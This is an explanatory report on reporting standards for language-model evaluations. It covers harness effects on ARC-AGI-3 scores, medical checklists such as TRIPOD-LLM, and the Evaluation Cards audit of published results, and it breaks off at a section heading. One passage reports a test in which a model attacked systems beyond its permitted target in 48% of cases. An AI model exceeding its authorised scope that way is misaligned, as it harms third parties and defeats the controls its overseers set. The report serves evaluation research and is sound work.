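# Reporting standards for capability and safety evaluations of large language models

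## What an evaluation report is and why its details matter

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of data to produce text and, increasingly, to operate other software. Nobody can tell what a model is able to do by reading its code, so developers, academics and governments test it. An evaluation is a planned test that yields evidence about what a model can do or how it behaves. An evaluation report is the published account of the test.

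A test of this kind includes a specific version of a model, a set of tasks, a scoring rule that turns answers into numbers or grades, and a result. It also needs a harness, the software that supplies prompts, tools and memory during the test and collects the answers. The ability or tendency that the evaluators want to measure is called the construct. For example, skill at mathematics is a construct, and fifty problems with an answer key are one way to try to measure it. Evaluators also decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, extra training and computing power to bring out what a model can do.

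Evaluation results reach the public in several ways. A developer usually publishes a model report, called a "model card" or "system card", with a new model and puts the best figures in a launch post. Academics publish papers, many of which introduce a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for use on many models. Leaderboards rank models on such benchmarks. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also publish findings. An evaluation is called first-party when a developer tests its own model and third-party when someone independent does the testing.

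### Capability, safety and the main types of test

A capability evaluation measures how well a model can perform a kind of task. A safety evaluation examines dangerous capabilities, harmful tendencies or the strength of safeguards. The two overlap. For example, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch post for its flagship model, reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. That skill is useful to a security team, but it is also the kind of ability that OpenAI treats as a danger under its own risk rules.

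The simplest type of test is the automated benchmark, a set of questions that software can mark. In an agent task, the model is given a job with many steps, such as operating a desktop computer, and scored on what it gets done. In a red-team test, people or another model look for inputs that get past the model's safeguards or make it misbehave. A propensity test measures what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. OpenAI built one around hard or impossible hacking tasks and counted how often the model went beyond the target it had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra did so in none. In an uplift study, one group of people does a task with the model's help and another does it without. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results.

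Much of this variety is recent. *Cataloguing LLM Evaluations* (2023), a discussion draft from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, lists question sets and red teaming as the ways to test a model, and formulas, human judges and other models as the ways to score it. The draft found no tests for long-horizon planning or resistance to shutdown. It also found no agreed methods, so two teams measuring the same attribute could test and score it quite differently.

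By contrast, OpenAI's launch post for Astra has a table of alignment results, which concern whether the model does what its users and developers intend. Four of the six rows come from tests that OpenAI labels "internal". Outsiders cannot rerun a test that the developer keeps private, so the report is their only evidence, and it can lack detail. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post. Astra's rate on an internal test of hallucination (the production of false statements) changed from 4.2% to 2% within a few hours, then returned to 4.2%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told her that the system card has "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits even the number of test items. The gap between the two rates would be 11 answers on a 500-item test but 1,100 on a 50,000-item test. OpenAI's spokesperson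 attributed such shifts to noise of a few percentage points between model versions, harnesses and runs, an explanation that may well be right but that nobody outside the company can check.

### Reporting a test, running it and passing it

People often confuse three kinds of rule. A reporting standard is an agreed list of what a report must disclose. A conduct standard sets out how evaluators must run the test. A threshold is the test result that triggers an action, such as a release, a delay, or a stronger safeguard.

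The testing policy of ARC Prize, a nonprofit that builds benchmarks, consists mostly of rules for conducting tests. ARC Prize hides the tasks from developers, switches off web search, gives each model a single run, and caps spending at $10,000 a run. The policy also has reporting rules, under which ARC Prize labels each result on its newest benchmark with the harness, declares any tools, and notes when it leaves out a setting. An example of a threshold is the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's risk framework. OpenAI says that its model Astra meets this level and therefore needs stronger safeguards.

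A report can satisfy every reporting rule even when the test it describes is poor. Suppose a developer wants to show that its chatbot will not help anyone poison another person. Its staff write twenty questions in English, each containing the word "poison", ask the model each question once, and count a reply as a refusal if it includes "I can't". All twenty replies count as refusals. The developer publishes the questions, replies, scoring code, model version and date, leaving nothing undisclosed. But the test includes no questions in other languages or without the word "poison", and the scoring would count a reply as a refusal even if it began "I can't recommend this, but" and then gave instructions. If a regulator required 95% refusals, the chatbot would still pass.

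The full report at least lets a reader find these faults quickly. A careful test with a thin report may be excellent, but readers can't tell that from the report.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, has a few possible actions, and must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Official scores come from 55 games that the foundation does not publish.

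The score is not the share of games that a model solves. For each level, the foundation takes the number of actions *h* that a middling successful human tester needed and the number *a* that the model needed, and computes

S = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

A model that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 earns 1% for that level. An unfinished level earns nothing, later levels count more, and the total score is the average over all games. Quite different performances can therefore get similar scores. A model that finished every level with about 26% more actions than the human baseline would score roughly 63%. A model that matched the baseline on the first four levels of every five-level game but never finished the fifth would score 67%.

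On 3 September 2026, the day Astra launched, ARC Prize published results for it under two harnesses and at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that governs how much the model works through in private before it acts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores, from which the gaps follow by subtraction:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
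|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The Provider Adapter runs were also the cheaper ones, at roughly $17,000 to $23,000 each against $26,000 to $50,000 under the Standard harness.

Both columns show results for the same model on the same games, but the two harnesses handled memory differently. Under the Standard harness, which gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and, when the conversation grows long, condenses the earlier part, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

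OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains why this matters so much in a game. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, and once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages. GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at each move from a record of past moves and some brief notes. With both settings changed, its score on the public demonstration games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that result, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra support the same conclusion.

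A reader who saw only the 99.9% would conclude that Astra plays these games about as efficiently as people do and that the benchmark has nothing left to measure. The rest of that column would suggest that reasoning effort hardly matters. A reader who saw only the 62.7% would conclude that Astra is a strong player but still well short of the human baseline, and the rest of the Standard column would suggest that effort matters a great deal. Each reader's conclusions would be correct only for Astra with the harness that produced those scores. Both headline figures are also the best of six. At equal effort, the harnesses differ by 36 points at "max" and 45 at "high".

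Comparing models makes the problem worse. OpenAI's launch post lists Astra's 99.9% alongside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A footnote discloses that Astra ran in OpenAI's harness with two changed settings, but it does not mention that Astra scored 62.7% in the other harness, or that Sol's score came from that harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the press, including The Next Web in its own launch coverage, then repeated the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8%. In the same harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a large gap, but 55 points instead of 92.

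The Decoder had made a similar mistake in July, when *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. The two scores came from different task sets as well as different harnesses. Sol's came from the public games, which ARC Prize keeps off its official leaderboard. Readers can't easily correct for the difference, because the benchmark's founding paper describes the hidden games as much harder than the public ones, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as easier.

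The founding paper had a decent reason to rule out harnesses on the official leaderboard. Researchers had built one around a few public games, and with it an earlier Claude model went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. A score from a harness like that mostly reflects the ingenuity of whoever wrote it. General memory settings that any customer can switch on are different, and François Chollet, the foundation's co-founder, accepted them in his reply to OpenAI, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported", as The Decoder quotes him. ARC Prize now uses the two harnesses to measure different things: how models compare under identical conditions, and how well each does with the features its maker built for it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* admits both kinds of result. That seems right, but it works only if each score is reported with the harness that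 produced it.

The published details also reveal weaknesses in the test itself. Under the Standard harness, Astra unexpectedly scored higher with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%). ARC Prize's policy is to run each configuration once, so readers cannot tell whether the difference is a real effect or chance. The costs ARC Prize published also show that all twelve runs exceeded the policy's $10,000 limit for a single run.

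ARC-AGI-3 may be an extreme case, since forgetting does more harm in a game with hidden rules than in most tasks. On other benchmarks, the size of the harness's effect varies widely. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the choice among models of similar strength. They cite a software engineering test on which six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other under one shared harness, while one of the six, Claude Opus 4.5, gained 9.5 points when it was moved to Claude Code, its developer's own harness. By contrast, on *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment-banking work, the choice among three harnesses made only a modest difference to the quality of the work, though a large one to the time it took.

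Some of the reported spread may not come from the harnesses themselves. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a case in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. The paper compares any claimed effect with the variation between unchanged reruns. It found real effects in particular pairings of model and harness, but their direction changed from model to model. *SciWorkBench* (2026), which compared four models under the same two harnesses on scientific work, shows the same pattern. A reader therefore cannot apply a standard correction for an unnamed harness, because its effect might be zero or forty points, in either direction.

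ARC Prize labels its harnesses because its own policy requires it, but that policy covers only one family of benchmarks. A cross-domain standard would specify such disclosures for capability and safety evaluations in any field. Does one already exist? If not, what must it contain, and who should write and maintain it?

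## Reporting checklists for medical studies of language models

Medical journals have used reporting checklists for decades, and since 2024 medical researchers have written several for studies of language models. These checklists apply only to health research, but anyone drafting a broader standard can use them as worked examples and learn from their faults.

### How medical researchers make a reporting guideline

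The EQUATOR Network is an international effort to make published health research more accurate and transparent. It keeps a library of reporting guidelines and advises people writing new ones. Its *How to develop a reporting guideline* defines a guideline as a checklist, flow diagram or structured text that helps authors report one type of research, "developed using explicit methodology", so one laboratory's informal list of recommendations does not qualify. *Guidance for Developers of Health Research Reporting Guidelines* treats agreement among experts as a crucial feature, and cites a review of 81 guidelines that found their development was often inadequate.

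The usual process begins with a literature review. The organisers check that no suitable guideline exists and collect evidence on what published papers leave out. In the process described in *Microbiology Investigation Criteria for Reporting Objectively (MICRO)*, they also identify information relevant to possible bias. They then use these findings to draw up a long list of candidate items.

A panel of experts then votes on the list by the Delphi method. Each member rates every item anonymously, the organisers share the ratings and comments, and the panel votes again, sometimes more than once. Because the ratings are anonymous, a well-known member's opinion counts for no more than anyone else's, and members can change their minds without embarrassment. A smaller group meets to settle the disputed items. The organisers write up the checklist, ideally test it on real papers, and publish it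 with a longer document that explains each item and gives examples. They then promote the guideline and revise it from time to time.

Developing a reporting guideline takes years. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues' *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)* (2021) set out five stages, from literature reviews to dissemination, for a guideline on medical prediction models that use machine learning. The group had announced the project in April 2019, according to the finished guideline, Collins and colleagues' *TRIPOD+AI statement* (2024). ChatGPT was released more than three years after the announcement and more than a year before the guideline was published. The executive group behind a sister guideline, *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, met in person 11 times over four years.

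### TRIPOD-LLM and how it was made

The original TRIPOD guideline (2015) covers clinical prediction models, which estimate, for example, a patient's chance of having or developing a disease. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, extended it to studies that develop, tune, prompt or evaluate a language model for use in healthcare. They had good reason to think the older versions insufficient, because a language model's answers depend on how the user words the prompt, can vary from one run to the next, and are often free text that someone has to judge.

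TRIPOD-LLM is strictly a reporting standard. Gallifant and colleagues call its contents minimum recommendations. They do not prescribe how to evaluate a model or offer the checklist as a way to grade a study's quality.

The TRIPOD-LLM group also developed its guideline very quickly. Two members drafted the candidate items, which the wider group expanded to 64. On 1 March 2024 the group opened a survey to 56 people, and 26 completed it, rating each item on a four-step scale from "can be omitted" to "essential for inclusion". An expert panel met online on 22 April, the day before the survey closed, and again on 24 April. It discussed every item that fewer than half the respondents had rated essential, until nobody objected to the outcome. The group registered the guideline with EQUATOR as "under development" on 2 May, after the consensus meeting. A preprint, *The TRIPOD-LLM Statement*, was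 online by 25 July, and the journal version followed in January 2025.

To work quickly, the group held only one round of voting, so respondents never saw how others had voted or had the chance to reconsider, which is the main purpose of a Delphi exercise. Of the 26 respondents, 14 came from North America, and 20 worked mainly in AI, clinical informatics or a related field. Gallifant and colleagues acknowledge that the process may have limited both the consensus and the range of opinion behind it.

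Their remedy was to publish early and keep revising. They planned for an expert panel to meet every three months, read new literature and public comments, and decide whether to change, merge, split or retire items. Authors must cite the version they used. For a technology that changes this fast, this approach seems better than publishing a carefully negotiated checklist five years late, provided that the panel keeps meeting.

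### How the items switch on

TRIPOD-LLM has 19 main items, most with several parts. According to the paper's text, there are 50 parts, 32 of which apply to every study, but the printed checklist has 49 rows, 28 of which apply to every study. Those 28 include the model's name and version, the sources and dates of the data, how the researchers designed their prompts, the qualifications of any human judges, and the availability of data and code.

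Whether each of the other 21 rows applies depends on the study's design and tasks. The author picks a research design: building a new model, developing methods, evaluating an existing model, or evaluating one in a healthcare setting. The author then picks one or more of nine tasks, such as classification, translation or summarising documents. A website filters the checklist accordingly and produces a form to submit with the paper.

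A team testing how well an existing model answers patients' messages would choose "LLM evaluation" as its design and "long-form question-answering" as its task. The design adds 13 rows to the 28 universal ones, including rows on the settings used to generate text, the date of the test for a closed model, and the computing power. The task adds one more, on measures of answer quality, for a total of 42. A team building a new model for basic text processing would have 32 rows to complete, including some on the model's architecture and training that the first team could skip.

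Switching items on and off spares authors irrelevant questions but can also remove relevant ones. A study classed only as an evaluation in a healthcare setting gets extra rows on registration, the study protocol and patient involvement. It loses the rows on computing power and text-generation settings, though these affect a model's answers just as much in a hospital as in a laboratory. "Conversational agent" is one of the nine tasks, but choosing it adds no rows. The row on the quality of generated text applies to question answering, retrieval, documentation, summaries and translation, but not to conversational agents. Authors can avoid both gaps by choosing more than one category, which the guideline permits. Whoever drafts a modular standard should still check each combination before publishing it.

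Researchers who test somebody else's model often cannot find out how the developer trained it. TRIPOD-LLM has them refer to the developer's own account if there is one, and otherwise state that the information is unavailable. This rule is worth copying because it lets readers distinguish details the researchers could not get from details they forgot to report.

### DEAL, CHART and their neighbours

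The DEAL checklist, also from 2025, divides studies more simply, between two versions. According to the EQUATOR Network's *Development, Evaluation, and Assessment of Large Language Models (DEAL) Checklist* (2025), DEAL-A is for studies that involve substantial model development, advanced techniques or comprehensive fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and DEAL-B is for simpler applications of a ready-made model, with minimal changes or a focus on prompts.

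An author can choose between DEAL's two pathways in seconds, which is harder with four designs and nine tasks. But DEAL separates studies by how much the researchers altered the model, and outside medicine this would put similar safety tests in different categories. For example, two teams might both test whether a model can help someone make a weapon. A team that only wrote prompts would belong under DEAL-B, while a team that fine-tuned the model to bring out its full ability would probably belong under DEAL-A. Readers would want much the same information from both teams, plus details of the fine-tuning from the second.

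CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, is for studies of chatbots that give health advice, a narrower subject than TRIPOD-LLM's. Gallifant and colleagues describe the two as complementary, and CHART would presumably serve the chatbot studies for which TRIPOD-LLM has no special rows. MI-CLEAR-LLM is a short list of minimum items for studies of the accuracy of language models in healthcare.

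More checklists are in development. *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline* is a protocol for developing one on the use of language models in qualitative health research, through a literature review followed by a Delphi process. Software engineering researchers have also published guidelines for studies of language models in their field. Each group has to work out separately how to describe a model, a prompt and a setting. Avoiding this duplicated effort is one practical reason for a shared core of reporting items.

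### What authors report and what they leave out

The largest adherence study covers radiology. In *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined 246 papers published between 30 November 2022 and the end of 2024. They chose important elements from TRIPOD-LLM and MI-CLEAR-LLM rather than scoring either checklist in full, and three reviewers looked for these elements in every paper. They also compared the 124 papers published before 25 July 2024, when TRIPOD-LLM first appeared online, with the 122 published on or after that date.

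| Detail reported | All papers | Before 25 July 2024 | From 25 July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics approval or waiver | 72.0% | 73.4% | 70.5% |
| Name of the model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Exact version | 27.6% | 26.6% | 28.7% |
| Date of access | 35.8% | 37.1% | 34.4% |
| Full prompts | 41.1% | 51.6% | 30.3% |
| Number of attempts per query | 22.8% | 27.4% | 18.0% |
| Temperature or similar settings | 16.7% | 13.7% | 19.4% |

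Temperature is a setting that controls the randomness of a model's answers. (The paper's text gives 13.8% for the last row, but its table gives 16.7%.) Nearly three-quarters of the papers had a statement on ethics approval, which medical journals have long expected. Papers reported details specific to language models much less often. Every paper named the model, but "GPT-4" covers several versions released over many months, and barely a quarter of the papers identified the version tested.

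Reporting did not improve in the later papers. Of the changes in the table, only the fall in the share of papers giving full prompts remained statistically significant after the team corrected for multiple comparisons. Some of that fall reflects a shift to giving only sample prompts, which 40.2% of the later papers did, up from 25.8% of the earlier ones.

The figures are good evidence of what authors omit when nobody asks them for it, but they do not show that the checklist failed. The TRIPOD-LLM preprint appeared in July 2024, and the journal version came out eight days after the last date in the sample. Many of the later papers must have been finished before their authors could have heard of the checklist, and Suh and colleagues acknowledge that papers published soon after the cut-off were unlikely to reflect it.

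The same caution applies to *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* (Unger, Soffer and colleagues, 2025), which scored 23 studies of kidney medicine against TRIPOD-LLM. Its authors searched for papers on 21 July 2024, four days before the date of the TRIPOD-LLM preprint. Most of the studies explained their background and aims adequately, but authors often described their data incompletely and left out how they had set up and prompted the model. Few shared their code. One study of the readability of ChatGPT's cancer information omitted the number of questions, as did OpenAI's system card for Astra, according to two Stanford researchers. A study of kidney transplant advice omitted the version of ChatGPT.

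A more recent review, *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* (Jeong, Cha and Suh, 2026), found much the same in papers that mostly came out after TRIPOD-LLM. It covered eight studies, two from 2024 and six from 2025, of chatbots designed for continuing conversations with patients or their caregivers. The reviewers counted a report of the prompts as "complete" only if it included the system prompt (the standing instructions that the chatbot receives from its maker), the user prompts, and the model's settings.

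Of the eight studies, five had exactly one of these and three had none. Only one cited a reporting guideline, TRIPOD-LLM. That paper was also the only one to report its system prompt, but it left out the user prompts and the settings, which shows that a study can cite a checklist without satisfying it. Eight studies are too few for a reliable rate, and some of the 2025 papers may have been under way before the guideline came out. Gallifant and colleagues want journal editors to enforce the checklist during peer review, but whether that would improve reporting is a separate question.

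Researchers who complete a reporting checklist can still only report what they know. Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, tested two models on 162 medical cases and attached a completed TRIPOD-LLM checklist. Their paper is far more informative than most of those in the radiology review, as it gives the wording of both prompts, the dates of each set of runs and the default settings. But they reached both models through the website of Perplexity, an AI search company, which did not label the model version, so they presumed that it was the latest release. By the time they filled in the checklist, nobody could recover the version. A reporting standard is most useful when evaluators read it before the test. Had these researchers planned around the version item, they could have looked for a service that let them select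 and record it.

### Which items would fit evaluations outside medicine

TRIPOD-LLM has already worked for a medical study that involved no patients or clinics. *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment* follows the checklist in describing a model that reads passages from reports of clinical trials and judges the risk of bias.

Most of the checklist could apply outside medicine. The table below sorts its 49 printed rows by whether they would make sense for an evaluation in any field. The sorting is a judgement, and it is generous because it counts a row as general if changing a few words would make it fit.

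| Where the row fits | Rows | Subjects, with TRIPOD-LLM's numbering |
|---|---|---|
| Any evaluation | 40 | Title, abstract, context and aims (1, 2, 3a, 4); data (5a–5e); model, settings and outputs (6a, 6c–6e); scoring and comparisons (7a–7e); labelling of data (8a–8c); prompts (9a, 9b); preparation of texts for summarising (10); computing power (12); ethics approval (13); funding, conflicts of interest, protocol, registration, data and code (14a–14f); results and model updates (17, 18); interpretation, limitations and intended use (19a–19d, 19f, 19g) |
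| Patients and clinical care | 7 | Place in the care pathway (3b); patient and public involvement (15); patient records and clinical outcomes (16a–16d); poor input data in clinical care (19e) |
| Building or tuning a model | 2 | Architecture and training (6b); instruction tuning (11) |

Several of the 40 general rows would be at least as useful outside medicine. Row 5c requires the dates of the oldest and newest text in both the training data and the test. Readers can use these dates to judge whether the model might have seen the answers in training, which is a concern with any public benchmark. In the radiology review, 71 of the 109 papers that tested models on clinical cases used public data without rewording it. Row 7d covers the qualifications of human judges, their instructions and how well they agreed. These details matter whether the judges are marking a diagnosis or a chatbot's refusal.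 Row 13, on ethics approval, would apply to an uplift study because it has human participants.

Some TRIPOD-LLM checklist items should apply more widely. TRIPOD-LLM requires only evaluations in healthcare settings to state whether a study protocol exists and whether the researchers registered the study in advance. If a developer had to publish its plan beforehand, or say that it had none, readers could see whether it chose the setting behind a headline score, such as Astra's 99.9%, before or after seeing the results.

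The clinical rows would need replacing. Row 3b, for instance, covers the patients a model is meant for, the clinicians or others who will use it, and its place in the patients' care. For a test of whether a chatbot helps would-be poisoners, the equivalent row would cover the kind of poisoner the evaluators had in mind, how much that person already knows, and which step of the crime the test represents.

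Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 also show a large gap in TRIPOD-LLM. Suppose one evaluator reports the 99.9% and another the 62.7%, and both fill in the checklist honestly. Each gives the model's name and version, the prompts, the temperature and the computing costs. No row mentions the harness, the model's memory between moves, or the reasoning effort. A careful evaluator might report them under row 6c, which covers how the model generated its text, but the examples there are the random seed, temperature, maximum length and penalties. Row 7e, on how the researchers compared the model with others, is the most likely to reveal the difference, because a reviewer could use it to ask whether the other models' scores came from the same harness.

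The gap matters in medicine too. Six of the eight cancer chatbot papers did not explain how the chatbot kept track of earlier parts of the conversation. TRIPOD-LLM has no row that specifically requires this information, and it has no row on tools. When evaluators run a public benchmark through an AI search company's website, as Bajwa and colleagues did, readers need to know whether the model could search the web while it answered. Gallifant and colleagues wrote the checklist with text-only models in mind, so a model that spends hours operating a computer is far outside its intended scope.

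The checklist also covers repeated runs only briefly. Row 6c mentions the consistency of outputs and row 19b lists statistical uncertainty among the limitations to discuss, but no row requires a study to report the number of runs or a margin of error with the score.

The omission of elicitation effort is harder to repair, because too little effort has different consequences in medicine and in safety. TRIPOD-LLM covers how researchers designed and selected their prompts, but not how long they kept trying, what else they tried, or whether the score was still rising when they stopped. If radiologists try only one plain prompt, they may underestimate a helpful tool, and a hospital may adopt it later than it could have. If evaluators try as little when testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, a low score could reassure people about a dangerous model.

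The checklist also has no item for reporting the decision that a safety result informs. Its only mention of thresholds, in row 6e, is about the cut-off for turning a predicted probability into a label such as "disease present". A safety evaluator would need to state which result would count as dangerous, whether anyone set that level in advance, and which safeguards were active during the test. TRIPOD-LLM's rows on data and code would need an exception for material too hazardous to release. STREAM, a checklist for tests of chemical and biological danger, is the other domain standard to compare on these points.

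## Researchers' frameworks for reporting evaluations in any field

Several groups of AI researchers have proposed reporting frameworks that, unlike the medical checklists, apply to any field. In June 2026 the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study AI evaluation, released Evaluation Cards, the closest of these to a cross-domain standard. Evaluation Cards combines a long list of things to report with a public website that checks about 100,000 published scores against part of that list. Smaller proposals cover one model's results, the design of one test, or the plan an evaluator makes before testing.

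### How Evaluation Cards was made

Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) began *Evaluation Cards* by reviewing existing recommendations. Database searches and expert suggestions produced 748 candidate papers, of which 52, published between 2020 and 2025, gave general advice on evaluating AI. The team extracted 730 separate recommendations from these 52 papers. Two reviewers independently coded each recommendation by subject, purpose and the stage of the work it concerned, and they agreed closely.

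Transparency and accountability were among the aims of 78% of the 730 recommendations, while 18% aimed at safety and resistance to abuse. Only 15 were coded as instrumentation, the category for tools, logging and the technical setup of a test. That category includes the harness, which changed Astra's score by 36 points or more, so a checklist that gave each subject the same share of space as the literature does would nearly omit it. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their review did not cover the newer work on testing agents.

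To organise the recommendations, the team compared seven existing frameworks, drew up 11 categories from them, and merged these into five after experts commented.

| Stage | Examples of what to report |
|---|---|
| Design | Purpose and audience, the construct, why the tasks measure it, statistical power, safeguards for human participants |
| Before execution | Analysis plan, scoring rules and judges, hidden questions, pilot runs, checks for questions that leaked into training data |
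| Execution | Logs of the run, changes made during it, control of elicitation, patterns of failure |
| Lifecycle | Access to the data, versions, when to repeat or retire the test |
| Reporting and publication | Interpretation of the results, comparisons between models, costs, materials for repeating the test |

This list covers more aspects of an evaluation than TRIPOD-LLM does. It includes pilot runs, elicitation, and models that recognise when they are being tested.

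The website uses only part of the list. Its main record has 28 fields for each benchmark, which Ghosh and colleagues limited to information likely to appear in published documents. They left out plans, pilot runs and changes made midway because evaluators would have to enter those by hand. The team also interviewed 12 people who run evaluations or use them in policy work (the abstract gives ten, but the table of participants lists twelve). The interviewers recruited them through their own contacts, mostly in North America, so the interviewees' praise for the website is only mild evidence that it works for its readers.

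### Tracing a score to its source

People usually quote a result as a model, a benchmark and a number, such as "GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH". But MATH has several versions, each with its own subsets. Evaluation Cards replaces the benchmark's name with a path of up to five levels: the family of related benchmarks, the composite index that published the result (if there was one), the individual benchmark, the subset of questions, and the metric. For the GPT-5 score, these are the MATH family, the index from the company Artificial Analysis, the MATH-500 benchmark, its advanced questions, and accuracy.

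One of the paper's worked examples uses six numbers that HELM, a long-running benchmark suite from Stanford, published for a version of GPT-4o: scores on five benchmarks and an average of 0.634. The software puts each number in its own record and labels the average as a summary so that nobody mistakes it for a sixth benchmark. It files the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, with other organisations' MMLU-Pro results. It also keeps HELM's name for the metric, which counts correct answers after the model has written out its reasoning, so readers can see that another organisation's plain "accuracy" may be a different measure.

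The website takes its scores from Every Eval Ever, a shared repository with a standard format for recording test runs. Volunteers contribute results, and conversion programs import them from common testing software. Descriptions of the benchmarks come from Auto-BenchmarkCards. This system uses a language model to read a benchmark's paper and data pages, then fills in a template, called a BenchmarkCard, with the benchmark's purpose, data, scoring method and limitations. Facts about the models, such as release dates, come from a third set of sources. Another program matches model names, since the same model may appear as "gpt-4" in one source and "OpenAI GPT-4" in another.

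The website then computes four signals.

| Signal | What the website checks |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether a result comes with the temperature and the maximum length of the output and, for agent tasks, with the harness, the plan and the limits on the run |
| Completeness | How many of the 28 fields for a benchmark have any content |
| Provenance | Who reported the score, and which risks the benchmark description lists |
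| Comparability | Whether scores for the same model, benchmark and metric differ by more than 5% of the metric's scale |

The completeness score is a simple average over the 28 fields, with part marks for fields that have several parts. For comparability, the website takes the highest and lowest reported scores and raises a flag if

(highest − lowest) / (length of the scale) > 0.05

The website makes this comparison between setups and between reporting parties. Astra's two best scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, would easily trigger the flag, and the website would list the recorded settings that differed. No medical checklist has a comparable check, because each covers only one study.

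Readers can choose a research view, which lists the missing settings by name, or a plain-language summary, which describes each missing setting in a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

### What the audit found

In early June 2026, the website held 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, from 30 organisations. (The abstract gives 101,843 results, but the difference doesn't affect the findings.) Ghosh and colleagues used the website to audit public reporting as a whole.

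| What they counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Combinations of model, benchmark and metric that lack at least one minimal reproducibility field | 48,698 of 50,461 (96.5%) |
| Median completeness of the 28 fields for a benchmark | 10.7% |
| Pairs of model and benchmark with only one reporting party | 98.2% of 49,865 |
| Groups of scores from several organisations that differ by more than 5% of the scale | 94 of 181 (51.9%) |

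Anyone arguing for a standard can already use these figures, but each one combines what evaluators left out with what the website failed to collect.

#### Missing settings

A blank field could mean that the evaluator never published the setting, or published it somewhere the software did not look. The HELM example looks like the second case. The printed record contains no temperature and gives the version of the testing software as "unknown", but it came from a file of leaderboard scores, and HELM documents its methods in detail elsewhere, as *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) points out. A person who followed the links from the software's sources might fill some of the gaps, though Ghosh and colleagues may be right that any platform using the same sources would find the same ones.

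Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, searched by hand for evaluation details on three models. (EvalCards and Evaluation Cards are separate projects, though Ruchira Dhar worked on both.) For OLMo 2, an openly documented model, they found the metric for all nine capability benchmarks, but only by cross-checking research papers and benchmark websites. For Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, they could not establish the metric or the prompting method for any of 13 benchmarks. An automated collector that read only the tables of scores would record both models as undocumented, even though OLMo 2's developer had published the details in scattered places and Google had apparently not published them.

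Three models are too few to estimate how common each case is. Someone could find out with fairly little work by drawing a few hundred blank fields at random from the website and looking for the missing values. Until then, the 96.5% shows that a reader who relies on the collected record can rarely rerun a test, but not how often evaluators did not disclose the settings.

The same doubt applies to the comparison between developers and outsiders. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both had reported, third parties' records contained an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and developers' records contained 0.0%. The 0.0% figure suggests that contributors copied the developers' scores from summary tables without the footnotes, though developers may well also report less.

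#### Whether temperature is the right setting to count

Temperature was missing from 93.9% of the combinations, and the maximum output length from 95.6%. Evaluators who run a model on their own computers choose both settings, and both can change the score. Some providers, however, fix the temperature of their hosted models, and the evaluator may not be able to find out its value. The website's formula counts each field only as filled or empty, so a field left empty for this reason counts as a reporting failure. TRIPOD-LLM's rule for unavailable information avoids this problem.

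The minimal test also leaves out settings that matter more for recent models. Under one harness, Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on its reasoning effort. Every Eval Ever has fields for reasoning settings and the prompt template, but a result can pass the reproducibility check with both empty. The 3.5% of combinations that pass may therefore not be reproducible, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the check ignores random seeds and hardware.

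For agent tasks, every record lacked the plan and the limits. The paper gives no rate for harness information, and its definitions are inconsistent about whether the check requires it. One passage lists the harness among the extra fields for agent tasks, and another lists only the plan and the limits.

#### Benchmark documentation

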